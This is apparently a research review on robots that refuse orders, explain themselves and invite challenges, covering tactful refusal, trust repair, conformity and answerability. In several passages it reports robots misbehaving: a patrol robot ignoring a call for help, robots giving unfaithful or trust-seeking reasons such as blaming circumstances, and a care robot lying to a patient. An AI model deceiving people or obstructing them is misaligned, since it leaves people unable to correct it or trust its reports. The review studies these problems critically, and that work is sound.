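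*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) provides some support for this. In this online experiment, 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head, and participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. They mainly wanted to know why the robot had failed. When it shook its head without moving its arm, they also wanted to know why it had disobeyed.

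Some people may not welcome a robot that speaks first. *When May I Help You?* (2026) compared a robot that offered groups help with puzzles before they asked to one that waited for a request. Participants with experience of robots solved one puzzle in less than half the time with the robot that offered help, but they rated it as less intelligent. The 20 participants without such experience felt more uncomfortable with the robot that waited. The study was about offering help rather than giving reasons, but a robot in a corridor meets the same mixture of people and can't ask each of them about their experience.

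A sensible compromise is to give a short answer and offer more on request. Stange and Kopp's robot first states what it is doing or intends to do, and gives a fuller causal explanation only if the user asks. The first version could explain only its current behavior. A user study showed that this wasn't enough, so they added a memory of past behavior. That memory would also help someone on a street who has to get past the robot before asking what it was doing.

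### The patrol robot in the park

The patrol robot that ignored a bystander's call for help shows how much a few words can matter. Arnold and colleagues describe the incident as happening on a boardwalk, but press reports place it in a park. According to Gizmodo, Cogo Guebara saw a fight break out in the parking lot of Salt Lake Park, near Los Angeles, and pressed the robot's emergency alert button several times. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean. Another witness phoned the police, and an injured woman was taken away on a stretcher.

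The robot had "POLICE" written across it in huge letters, IFLScience notes, so Guebara had good reason to expect its alert button to bring officers. But the robot had no way to summon them, according to the police chief's account in Futurism's *The robot told the woman calling for help*.

Detecting her need should have been easy, since she kept pressing the button. The robot spoke at the right moment, but only to order her out of its way, and it gave no reason. Saying "I can't call the police. Phone 911" would have taken a few seconds and corrected her belief that it could.

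During a fight, the robot can mostly postpone the fuller answer that Arnold and colleagues propose, which covers its role and rules. It should start with the sentence that changes what the listener does next, and can add the rest if she asks. A resident who wants the robot to patrol the parking lot more often has more time and would want to know which official to contact.

Briggs and colleagues similarly expect that refusals under time pressure will work only if they are brief and to the point. Where someone could get hurt, they expect that refusals will also have to be direct and clear. Their paper doesn't test these hypotheses.

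### How bluntly to refuse

When a robot refuses an order on moral grounds, it also criticises the person who gave it. In politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in a 1987 book, *face* is the public self-image that people want to protect. Negative face is a person's claim to act freely and without imposition, and positive face is their wish for others to approve of them and of what they want. A *face threat* is anything said or done that damages either. A moral refusal threatens both, because it obstructs the person's plan and expresses disapproval of it.

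Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, predicted that a refusal works best when its face threat is proportional to how wrong the request is. They tested this online with 60 people and analysed the answers of 58. Participants watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students to play Battleship. One student left to take a phone call, and the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet.

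The robot responded with a mild question or a rebuke. In the wallet case, it either asked the student if she was sure she should be asking this, or said "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw all four combinations and rated the robot's harshness on a scale from "not enough" to "too much". They also rated how likeable it was, and the researchers compared this with a rating from before the requests.

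| Request | Robot's response | Harshness | Change in likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game hint | Mild question | About right | No clear change |
| Game hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | Clear drop |
| Look in wallet | Mild question | Not harsh enough | No clear change |
| Look in wallet | Rebuke | About right | No clear change |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Jackson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for a game hint is overwhelming, with a factor of about 89,000, but the evidence that the mild question was too soft for the wallet request is weak, with a factor of 2.7. Only the excessive rebuke clearly made the robot less likeable, so they recommend erring on the side of mildness.

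That advice also makes sense for contestability, because the robot may have misunderstood. If the wallet belongs to the student who asked, a question makes it easy for her to say so, whereas a rebuke falsely accuses her. Briggs and colleagues propose that a robot soften its response, look for more evidence or ask a question when it is unsure whether a request violates a norm or whether the person realises that it does. They also suggest considering who else is listening, since a rebuke in front of others makes the person lose more face. They describe an experiment that could test the effect of observers and social status, but they haven't run it.

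A robot can refuse mildly without being vague. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found in *What a Thing to Say!* that people considered direct, formal wording more effective and appropriate for a robot than indirect, informal wording. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated the work online with 200 people, and their results supported the earlier ones. A polite statement such as "I can't look in her wallet without her permission" may therefore work better than a question that only hints at a refusal, and it also states the condition that would have to change.

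Designers shouldn't decide how blunt a robot should be based only on how much people like it. In a follow-up to the wallet experiment, summarised by Briggs and colleagues, 118 people watched robots and humans of different apparent genders. Male participants liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly, but liked a female-presenting robot less after it did the same. Robots trained on such ratings would learn to object less firmly when they presented as female.

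A robot that copies how people refuse requests may also misstate its reasons. In *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests* (Bisel and Kramer, 2014), 234 working adults responded to an unethical request from a supervisor, coworker or subordinate. They tended to cite company policy and avoid openly moral reasons. This may save face at work, but a robot that cited policy when policy hadn't determined its decision would be giving an unfaithful explanation.

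### Questions that sound like agreement

Asking a question instead of refusing can backfire if it is the wrong question. A robot's language software often works out what an order refers to before another part of the robot checks whether the action is allowed. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, Jackson and Williams describe someone telling a robot to "break her phone" when the robot knows of two women with phones. The robot would ask whether to break Shauna's phone or Leah's, even if its moral rules would never let it break either.

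In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams tested the effect of such questions on 58 other people, in two groups of 29. Everyone first watched a video of a laboratory computer running an experiment. In a second video, one group saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other group saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Before and after the second video, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

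Both ratings rose about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the harmful request, which researchers usually regard as a large effect. People thought the robot was more willing to do damage, and they became more tolerant of the damage themselves, though they had clearly considered it wrong before the second video.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the human's request, rather than the robot's question, might have caused the change. The comparison group never heard anyone propose knocking over a computer. A better comparison would keep the harmful request and have the robot refuse it. The wallet experiment provides partial evidence about the cause, because people's views on whether it was permissible for the robot to comply didn't depend on which response it gave. But both responses expressed disapproval, so the experiment doesn't show what a neutral question would have done.

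Even if the cause is uncertain, the precaution is easy to take. Before asking "Which one?", the robot can check whether it would be allowed to carry out any of the possible meanings, and refuse straight away if none is acceptable. Jackson and Williams suggest "I cannot damage laboratory equipment" as a natural level of detail, more specific than "I cannot damage things" but broader than a refusal that covers only the two computers in the room. They also suggest asking whether the person really wants a computer knocked over. They planned to test these phrasings, but the experiment didn't include them.

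To leave room for a challenge, a robot can ask whether the rule applies instead of which object the person means. The answer to "Is one of these computers scrap?" could make the request acceptable, whereas asking "left or right?" implies that it already is. The first question should be less likely to suggest that the robot is willing to comply, though this also needs testing.

### When a request is both wrong and impossible

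Sometimes a robot has two good reasons to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues imagine that Alice has forgotten her computer. She tells a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess the password to his laptop. Helping her would be wrong, and the robot's arms are too weak to carry the backpack.

If the robot mentions only its weak arms, Alice may conclude that it has no moral objection to her plan. She might reply, "Then just bring me the laptop," and the robot would have to raise a moral objection it hadn't mentioned. If it mentions only the moral objection, she may think it could carry the backpack. If she then explains that Bob gave her permission, her challenge succeeds, but the robot still can't help, and its second reason may look like an excuse for not conceding. Giving both reasons avoids these problems,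 but it takes longer and may make the moral reason seem less important.

To find out what people prefer, Hanson and colleagues showed 97 participants videos of a small Nao robot standing between two people, one of them asleep. The other told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, so the requests varied in how wrong they were and in how hard they would be for the robot. Each participant judged three requests and chose among four refusals for each one:

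| What the refusal included | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Only the moral reason | 132 |
| Both reasons | 126 |
| Neither reason | 20 |
| Only the robot's limited ability | 13 |

Participants wanted the moral reason in 89% of cases, but they were almost evenly split on whether to add the practical one. Making the request more wrong or more difficult didn't change these preferences. Some who chose only the moral reason objected that whether a robot throws liquid at people shouldn't depend on how well it can aim. Some who chose both thought mentioning the robot's limits would discourage further requests or help people understand what it could do.

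In the scheme of Slavkovik and colleagues, a machine checks whether an order is feasible before it checks the order against norms. If it stopped when it found the order infeasible and reported only that, it would give the kind of refusal that people chose least often. It should therefore finish checking the norms before it replies.

The experiment may understate the value of giving both reasons. Participants had read about the robot's abilities beforehand, so they learned little from hearing about them again. They also had plenty of time and considered even the mildest request fairly wrong. The robot could first tell Alice "I won't help you get into Bob's laptop" and, if there is time, add "and I couldn't carry his backpack anyway." She would then know that even with Bob's permission, she would need to find someone else to carry the bag.

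### Wording that leaves room for a reply

In an online study by Stange and Kopp, 97 people watched a robot do surprising things and then heard it explain them. The explanations made three of four unwelcome behaviors seem more desirable. That helps if the behavior was justified, but if it wasn't, a clear and polite explanation may talk people out of a valid objection.

Four additions could make an objection easier. The examples imagine a robot waiting on a ramp that its map has missed.

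| What the robot adds | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The fact it relied on | "My map marks this as level sidewalk." | Tested for usefulness |
| How sure it is | "The map may be out of date." | Proposed, with little direct testing |
| What would change its decision | "If this is a ramp, I'll move." | Tested for helping people predict the robot |
| Who can change the decision | "My operator can move my waiting place." | Proposed |

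Giving the key facts behind an action has the best support. In the kitchen survey, Wang and colleagues asked people to rate the usefulness of six kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. Explanations that gave the key facts averaged 4.38. Those that gave only the action or only the overall goal averaged about 1.6, and a long list of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88. In the dishwasher case, the key facts are that the door is closed and that the robot can't open it while holding cups. The user could dispute either fact, whereas "I'm cleaning the kitchen" gives her nothing to dispute. However, participants only rated the explanations and couldn't challenge them.

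There is less evidence on how robots should express uncertainty. Love and colleagues' entrance-hall robot sometimes mentioned its uncertainty, but their test didn't isolate the effect of this. Hanson and colleagues' robot gave exact chances of failure, such as 50%, though the researchers warn that people may interpret such phrases differently. "The map may be out of date" is more useful to a passer-by than a percentage, because she then knows what to check.

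In Love and colleagues' study, telling participants what the robot would otherwise have done didn't help them predict its behavior, but correcting a robot is a different task. A robot that says "If this is a ramp, I'll move" is asking the listener for one fact that she can see and the robot may have missed.

Arnold and colleagues' suggestion that the patrol robot name the official who can redirect it is also untested. Naming the official would help most when the person in front of the robot can't change the decision herself. On a street, the robot might say, "My map marks this as level sidewalk. If it's a ramp, I'll move," and give the operator's details and its uncertainty about the map in a second answer.

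An invitation to object also has to accurately reflect what the robot can do. A robot whose controller can't use what people say shouldn't promise to move. It should say that it can't take corrections and tell people how to reach someone who can move it.

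## Testing whether people can and do challenge the robot

A robot's reason can lead people to challenge its decision or discourage them from doing so. When a robot blocking a curb ramp says "My map marks this as level sidewalk," a wheelchair user may answer that the map is wrong, or she may assume the robot is right and look for another way out of the road. If a researcher later asked how much she trusted the robot, she would probably give it a higher score in the second case, even though it would still be blocking the ramp.

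Most experiments on robots' reasons have relied on ratings, including the 89-person study of the shopping robot's answers. Ratings can't distinguish people who have no objection from people who keep one to themselves.

### Justifications that win back trust

When two norms conflict, a robot has to break one to keep the other, and somebody will probably disapprove. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments on this problem, with 3,596 participants in total. Justifications that cited the norms and values behind the robot's action reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did. They worked even on people who thought the robot had made the wrong moral choice.

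In the paper's interpretation, people blame the robot for breaking a particular norm while also appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

Suppose the robot on the ramp tells the wheelchair user, "I stayed here because robots must keep out of the road until they can cross safely." She may still think it should have moved, but she has learned that it follows a rule about traffic, so she has some reason to expect it to behave sensibly at the next crossing. On this reading, the robot deserves the extra trust, and she may still complain because she still blames it for blocking the ramp.

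The same result could also mean that the justification has made her less likely to challenge the robot. She disapproves less than before, so she may not report the ramp, and the map would stay wrong. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* points out that if a robot can't do a task well but is good at regaining trust, people are likely to rely on it when they shouldn't. A robot doesn't need good judgement to produce a justification. Whenever two norms conflict, the robot will have kept one of them, and a language model could cite that one whichever way the decision went.

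An experiment could separate the two readings by comparing a robot that usually decides well with one that usually decides badly, with both justifying their decisions in the same style. If people came to trust only the first robot, they would be responding to its competence. The experimenters could also give everyone a complaint form and check whether people with good grounds for complaint used it less after hearing a justification.

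People's approval of a robot's statement is a poor guide to whether it is true. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave 498 people one of three stories about a deceptive robot. In one, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease asks when her husband will be home, and her robot, which knows that he died years ago, answers that he will be home soon. People generally approved of this answer. They may have been right to, but their approval shows that people can rate a false statement well when a stronger norm seems to support it.

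The wording of a reason doesn't always affect people's judgements. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared explanations that appealed to the robot's own interests, other people's interests, what is good, what is logical, or what is normal. The choice made no significant difference when people saw the robot on video, but it made a few differences when the robot was in the room. For example, people held the robot less responsible for behavior involving liberty or oppression if it appealed to what is normal. This is worrying, because "this is what robots normally do" gives a listener very little to dispute. The three larger experiments compared justifications with explanations, so these results don't contradict them.

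People may also trust a system that gives no reasons. Delphi, an AI system trained on moral questions, gave people verdicts without justification, either through a humanlike robot or on a web page. People rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy, though they saw the lack of justifications as a weakness. Yet they hesitated to rely on such systems in future, so a trust rating may not predict whether people will use a robot's advice.

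### Trust after a refusal

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked trust through a single mission. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, which refused to help them halfway through. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot first had to help someone evacuate the building. In both groups the robot came back 30 seconds later. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals:

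| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The evacuation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to soften the refusal, but trust recovered almost completely by the end. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a rejection first and think about the reason later. The reason made much less difference on a longer questionnaire that players answered before and after the game. Average scores fell by 6.35 points without the reason and 5.79 with it.

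The robot was telling the truth, but the players didn't know that, so a lie would presumably have restored just as much trust. The players also couldn't argue with the robot, so a player who had found a more urgent emergency had no way to tell the robot about it.

Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A designer who chose explanations by their effect on trust would therefore have the robot blame circumstances even when they weren't the cause.

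Esterwood and Robert (2022) list apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the usual ways to repair trust. They don't include changing the decision, though someone with a good objection probably wants that most.

### Giving way to a protesting robot

Other experiments have recorded what people do when a robot objects. Briggs and colleagues summarise several in which people told a remotely controlled robot to knock down towers of soda cans. In the first, participants met a Nao robot as it finished building the red tower. It knocked down the other towers when told to, but protested when participants chose the red one. If they insisted, it kept protesting and eventually showed signs of distress. After three repeated orders, it knocked the red tower down.

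When the robot protested, nearly everyone who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Those who returned to the red tower usually tried again, but roughly a third to a half stopped before the robot had made all its refusals. The protests had this effect regardless of whether the robot had built the tower itself, whether it looked human, and whether it used speech or text.

A robot's objection can therefore stop people from acting, which is valuable when they are about to do harm. But knocking over soda cans harms nobody, and these experiments didn't compare good objections with bad ones. Some participants may have accepted the robot's reason, while others felt sorry for it or thought the experimenter would disapprove of them. If a robot's distress can stop people from knocking over cans, it might also stop a wheelchair user from asking a robot to move off a ramp, and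 she shouldn't have to overcome her sympathy to get out of the road.

The participants who persisted didn't need a good reason either, because the robot gave in after a fixed number of orders. A robot like this resists the first attempt and yields to the fourth, regardless of how good the argument is.

### Reasons that sound wrong

People become suspicious when a robot's reason makes no sense. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) analysed answers from 292 Americans who imagined a stranger offering them a cookie. The stranger was either a person or a Nao robot, and sometimes offered two dollars to anyone who ate the cookie. Both explained that they had been eating with friends and had cookies left over.

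On a seven-point scale, people rated this story's plausibility at 5.45 when the person told it and 2.75 when the robot did. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the stranger, and the less often they took the cookie. But Lebrun and colleagues didn't vary plausibility directly, and they asked about it after people had decided whether to eat. Someone who already suspected the robot may have rated its story lower for that reason.

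This kind of suspicion protects people only from reasons that sound wrong, but an unfaithful reason can sound plausible. People might also disbelieve a true reason, such as when a robot says it stopped because it mistook a shadow for a hole. Lebrun and colleagues also suspect that some people explain away an implausible statement because staying suspicious takes more mental effort.

### Following a robot that is wrong

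In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people would give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing others give it, which researchers call *conformity*. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes mixed results from early attempts to produce conformity with robots. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant effect when robots merely stated opinions, but Salomons and colleagues used a different set-up and found that people did conform to a group of robots. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites a reply titled "Adults still can't resist".

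Watching a conversation without joining it can also influence people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* describes an experiment in which seeing a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's opinions more than direct persuasion did. If one pedestrian accepts a robot's bad reason, others who are watching might therefore be less likely to dispute it.

More recent experiments have robots argue for wrong answers or give bad advice. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot. Students gave a preliminary answer, and then the robot argued for its own. It was right about six statements and wrong about the two easiest. Compared with what their ability predicted, 75% of the students shifted towards the robot's answers, whether it was right or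 wrong. Those with more experience of language models were more likely to follow it, especially on the two statements it got wrong.

The researchers also varied how certain the robot seemed on four questions of medium difficulty. Students agreed with it 94.4% of the time when it seemed certain and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain. Admitting doubt can make people more willing to disagree. But the robot was right on all four questions, so every student who disagreed got the answer wrong. Expressing uncertainty is useful only if the robot does it more when it is more likely to be wrong.

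Explanations can also give people grounds to object without leading them to do so. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a home healthcare robot that tells its user to take medication at 4 p.m., though the user remembers 5 p.m. Of the 166 who chose one of these times, 68% followed the robot. In some versions, the robot gave details from its records, including a mention of the family's shared account. With these details, about 35% of people suspected that someone else had altered the schedule, compared with under 5% without them. But 63% still followed the robot, compared with 73% without the details, and this difference was not statistically significant.

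Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards over-trust. That may be too strong, because nobody in the experiment knew which time was correct, and a robot's record may well be more reliable than the fictional person's memory the viewers were relying on. It is more troubling that some people followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or interference.

A friendly manner can make people forgive errors. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search for coded cubes with a robot dog controlled by a hidden operator. In some groups the dog was good at finding useful cubes, and in others it mostly failed. It also either followed the students and celebrated their successes with a "happy dance", or ignored them. Afterwards it recommended answers to nine visual puzzles, and five of those answers were wrong.

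Students followed the wrong recommendations of the incompetent but attentive dog about as often as those of the competent ones. They followed the incompetent, inattentive dog less often. Several students identified with the attentive dog's mistakes, and one said she didn't always get things right either. Such sympathy for a teammate could keep people from reporting a fault.

The advantage may not last. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that in another experiment, the more engaging robot had more trust to lose. Perhaps people forgive an engaging robot's mistakes until one feels like a betrayal.

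### Scoring good and bad challenges

None of these experiments shows whether a robot responds to the right objections. To find out, researchers could plant errors in some of its reasons. On a mock street, for example, they could give a robot a map that wrongly marks one ramp as level sidewalk but is correct at other corners. The error would determine where the robot waited and the reason it gave.

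A challenge would count as good if, by the robot's own rules, accepting it should change the decision. It would count as bad if it was false, irrelevant or contained no reason. The robot can either change its decision or keep it, so every challenge has one of four outcomes. Here is an invented example with two robots, each of which receives 100 good challenges and 100 bad ones:

| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
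|---|---|---|
| Good challenge, decision changed | 90 | 70 |
| Good challenge, decision kept | 10 | 30 |
| Bad challenge, decision changed | 80 | 10 |
| Bad challenge, decision kept | 20 | 90 |
| **Total changes** | **170** | **80** |
| **Total correct responses** | **110** | **160** |

Robot A changes its decision 170 times and Robot B 80 times, so counting only changes would make Robot A look more than twice as contestable. Robot A does accept more good challenges than Robot B (90 compared with 70), but it also accepts 80 bad ones, while Robot B accepts only 10. As a result, the person was right in 53% of the cases where Robot A changed its decision, compared with about 88% for Robot B.

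Psychologists have a standard way to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of good challenges that change the decision and F the share of bad ones that do. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A robot that ignores the content of challenges scores 0, however often it gives way. Robot A scores 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, and Robot B scores 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.81.

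Even if staying on a ramp when someone needs it is much worse than moving for no reason, Robot A is never the best choice. It misses 20 fewer good challenges than Robot B but makes 70 more needless changes, so it is better than Robot B only if a missed challenge is more than 3.5 times as bad as a needless change. In that case, a robot that moved for everybody would be better still, because it would miss 10 fewer good challenges than Robot A and make only 20 more needless changes. Robot A would still never be the best of the three with a different mix of good and bad challenges.

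The test also needs many challenges. Even with 100 of each kind, the margin of error on Robot A's 10-point gap between good and bad challenges is about 10 points, so the researchers could barely tell whether the robot was responding to the content at all. Participants may not produce enough bad challenges on their own, so some people would have to follow a script, for example by repeating an order, citing an irrelevant fact or falsely claiming to work for the city.

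Researchers could also put an error in the robot's stated reason but not in the data behind its decision. If the robot cites a cyclist who isn't there, but has a sound reason to wait, it should withdraw the statement and stay where it is. A score based only on whether the robot moves would miss the withdrawal, so researchers would have to record that too.

Disputes about values are harder to score. If a person thinks that clearing a ramp should take priority over waiting for a signal, researchers can't use the robot's rules to judge whether she is right, because she is disputing those rules. They could ask an independent panel, including wheelchair users, to judge such challenges beforehand. If the panel members disagreed, there would be no correct response to score, but the researchers could still record whether the robot passed the objection on to someone with the authority to change its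 rules.

### Errors that nobody mentions

A robot that handles every challenge well may still leave most of its errors uncorrected, because people have to notice an error and then decide to mention it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot gives 100 faulty reasons, and people notice 60 and object to 24 of those. If Robot B accepts 70% of the objections, it corrects about 17 errors. Robot A would accept 90% and correct about 22. But if people objected to 48 of the errors they noticed, Robot B would correct about 34. In this example, getting people to object more often corrects more errors than making the robot more willing to agree.

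Researchers therefore need to measure whether people notice the robot's errors separately from whether they object to them. A student who copied the robot dog's wrong answer may have missed the error, or may have seen it and deferred to the dog anyway. Better evidence might help a student who missed the error, and an easier way to object might help one who deferred. Researchers could ask each person privately at the end whether anything the robot said was wrong, since asking during the session would prompt people to look for errors. They should also count objections to correct reasons, because a design that makes people suspicious of everything would also lead them to notice and object to more real errors.

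The experiments on conformity suggest that children, people who like the robot, and perhaps people used to following AI systems may stay silent. The people who do speak up may not have the best objections. In the firefighting game, players with more negative attitudes towards robots trusted their teammate less at the end. Such people might complain more readily, whether or not the robot is wrong.

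Studies can also fail to recruit people who would have trouble objecting. Manor and colleagues tested undergraduates, and Webb and colleagues required fluent English. A test of street robots should also include Deafblind pedestrians such as Girma, and tourists who may understand a robot's reason but not know how to reply. It should report each group's results separately, because an average could look good even if nobody in one of these groups managed to object.

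### What researchers have measured so far

| Measure | Closest published work |
|---|---|
| Trust or approval after a reason | Common, including the three experiments on justifications and Webb and colleagues |
| Whether people follow the robot or give way | The soda-can experiments, González-Oliveras and colleagues, Manor and colleagues |
| Planted errors | Two of eight circuit questions and five of nine puzzles |
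| Whether people notice an error | Indirect evidence, such as the students' preliminary answers about circuits |
| Whether people voice an objection | Azhar and Sklar's "Disagree" button, which didn't ask for a reason |
| Whether the robot accepts good challenges and rejects bad ones | Simulations without human participants |
| Who notices an error and stays silent | None of the experiments described here |

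Cheng and colleagues' household simulations come closest to the four-outcome test because they included both true and false corrections, but they didn't test whether people would notice a mistake or be willing to mention it. Lee's "Are you sure?" experiments used the same challenge every time, so they can't show whether a model responds to the quality of an objection.

Esterwood and Robert noted in their 2022 review that research on human-robot interaction had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot rejecting or ignoring feedback. Later studies, including the one with the firefighting game, have examined refusals, but players of that game couldn't give the robot any feedback to reject.

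Extending the circuit study might be the quickest way to fill the gap. Its robot already argues for some wrong answers, and the study records what each student thought beforehand. Researchers could let the robot concede, encourage the students to argue back, and give some of them a sound argument and others a bad one. Circuit questions have correct answers, so the challenges would be easy to score. Repeating the test at a crossing, where people have less time and the robot is in their way, would be harder.

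## Who answers for a robot's reasons, and where people can appeal

Even Robot B, the better of the two in that invented test, rejected some valid challenges. The people who made those challenges still need someone who can move the robot or change its rules. Some critics would say they shouldn't have had to argue with a machine at all. In their view, a robot can't answer for what it does, and its reasons draw attention away from the company that can.

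### The argument against robots that give reasons

The objection has four steps:

1. Giving reasons for one's conduct means being answerable for it.
2. Only a moral agent, someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them, can be answerable.
3. Robots aren't moral agents.
4. So a robot that gives reasons is putting on a performance, which shields the people who made it.

The opening claim is too strong. An overloaded elevator that lights up a "too heavy" sign gives a true reason for not moving, and a passenger can change the outcome by stepping out. But people don't expect the elevator to answer for its decision, and if the sign comes on when the elevator is empty, they complain to the building's owner.

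Answerability also depends on who may demand a reason. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) treats an actor as answerable if other people are justified in demanding an explanation from it. They are justified if its action affected their interests or if they have another good reason to ask, such as maintaining trust in their shared care home.

In Kropf's main example, a small humanoid robot called NAO leads a group discussion in a care home and reveals personal information about a resident, Tom. Kropf argues that Tom may demand an explanation from the robot, just as he could from a person who had done the same. The robot might say, "I didn't mean to make you angry." Kropf accepts that this reply expresses no real remorse but still counts it as an answer.

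The answer is poor because it gives Tom nothing to challenge. If the robot said, "Nothing you told me was marked as private," he could reply that he had asked it not to share the story, or that it should treat all personal stories as private unless told otherwise.

Kropf also admits that the account looks circular, because a justified demand for an explanation both makes an actor answerable and shows that the actor is answerable, but replies that asking for and giving reasons is part of what answerability is. This is plausible among people, who developed the practice together. With robots, a company can create the practice by directing every complaint it receives to the machine, and that wouldn't make the machine the right party to answer them.

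### Answerability without blame

In reply to the second step, Kropf distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. An action is *attributable* to someone if it expresses their character or beliefs. They are *answerable* for it if others may ask for their reasons, and *accountable* if others may blame them when those reasons aren't good enough. Kropf agrees that accountability requires a moral agent. Care robots feel no remorse and can't meaningfully accept punishment, so they aren't accountable. But Kropf thinks that critics who say robots can't be answerable for these reasons have confused answerability with accountability.

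Kropf also argues that people can be answerable for things they didn't intend. Suppose a robot bumps into a nurse, Ben, who then bumps into a patient, Eva, causing her to spill hot coffee and hurt herself. Eva didn't see the robot, so she can reasonably ask Ben why he pushed her. If people had to answer only for intentional actions, she would need to hear his answer before she knew whether she was entitled to ask.

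Ben is a moral agent throughout, so the example doesn't show that something incapable of intentions can be answerable. Kropf must therefore also claim that a robot's priorities and learned patterns work like reasons because they lead it to choose one action over another. This is convincing for the shopping robot, but less so for a trained controller whose learned patterns nobody can read.

Kropf's last requirement is sincerity, which robots can meet only in a minimal sense, by giving explanations that reliably express the processes guiding their actions. Kropf thinks we can rule out conscious deception by current robots, but their explanations can still be unfaithful to those processes, as when a language model cited nonexistent variables in Love and colleagues' memory exercise. Engineers therefore have to build and test for even this minimal sincerity.

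If answerability means only that people may demand a true account and dispute it, some robots can probably be answerable without being moral agents. But people who give a bad answer often have to do something more, such as pay for a damaged wheelchair, and these robots can't do that.

### Judging robots by their behavior

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that some robots could be morally responsible. The argument builds on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through reactions such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, a responsible agent is a fitting target of such reactions.

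Gogoshin argues that praise and blame mostly respond to behavior, because people can't see each other's motives. People seldom ask why someone behaved well, and when they ask why someone behaved badly, they often hear a rationalisation. Praise and blame also mostly change behavior. For example, a man who breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match may keep his next promise just to avoid being hurt by his friend's resentment again. If responsibility requires only the capacity to follow moral norms reliably, a robot with that capacity would qualify.

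Gogoshin leaves others to determine whether engineers can build such a robot. The argument has a different problem for contestability, because reasons play very little part in it. A trained robot that stored no rules would qualify if it behaved well enough. But people mostly need a robot's reasons when it has behaved badly, and its good record at other corners doesn't help a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

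The point about hidden motives also applies less to some robots than to people, because we can inspect those robots' reasons as well as their behavior. An engineer can read the shopping robot's rules and run its decision again, but nobody can check whether the man kept his next promise for the right reason.

Gogoshin concedes that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum", since robots can't feel guilty or be forgiven, and that people could use them as scapegoats. As a remedy, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", social institutions that take responsibility for those who can't and give wronged people somewhere to turn. Gogoshin thinks society already needs these for some human wrongdoers. So even if a robot can be responsible, someone it has harmed still needs an institution to go to.

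### Whether a robot's reasons shield its makers

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) support the critics' conclusion in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They oppose building machines that reason about morality without a person's direct input, and point out that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. For example, an AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do.

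They also object to calling robots "moral", because the word suggests that a robot cares about people. The label could help a company sell robots while deceiving their users. They would rather designers made robots safe and described them as safe. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

The warning about language is fair, but calling a robot safe doesn't remove the moral choices from its design. In one of van Wynsberghe and Robbins' own examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. They use the case to show how hard it is to decide what a machine should do. Yet the car causes this problem by applying a simple safety rule, without any moral reasoning, and the woman has no way to tell it that she's being attacked. Its designers have ranked road safety above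 her escape, whether or not they thought of that as a moral decision.

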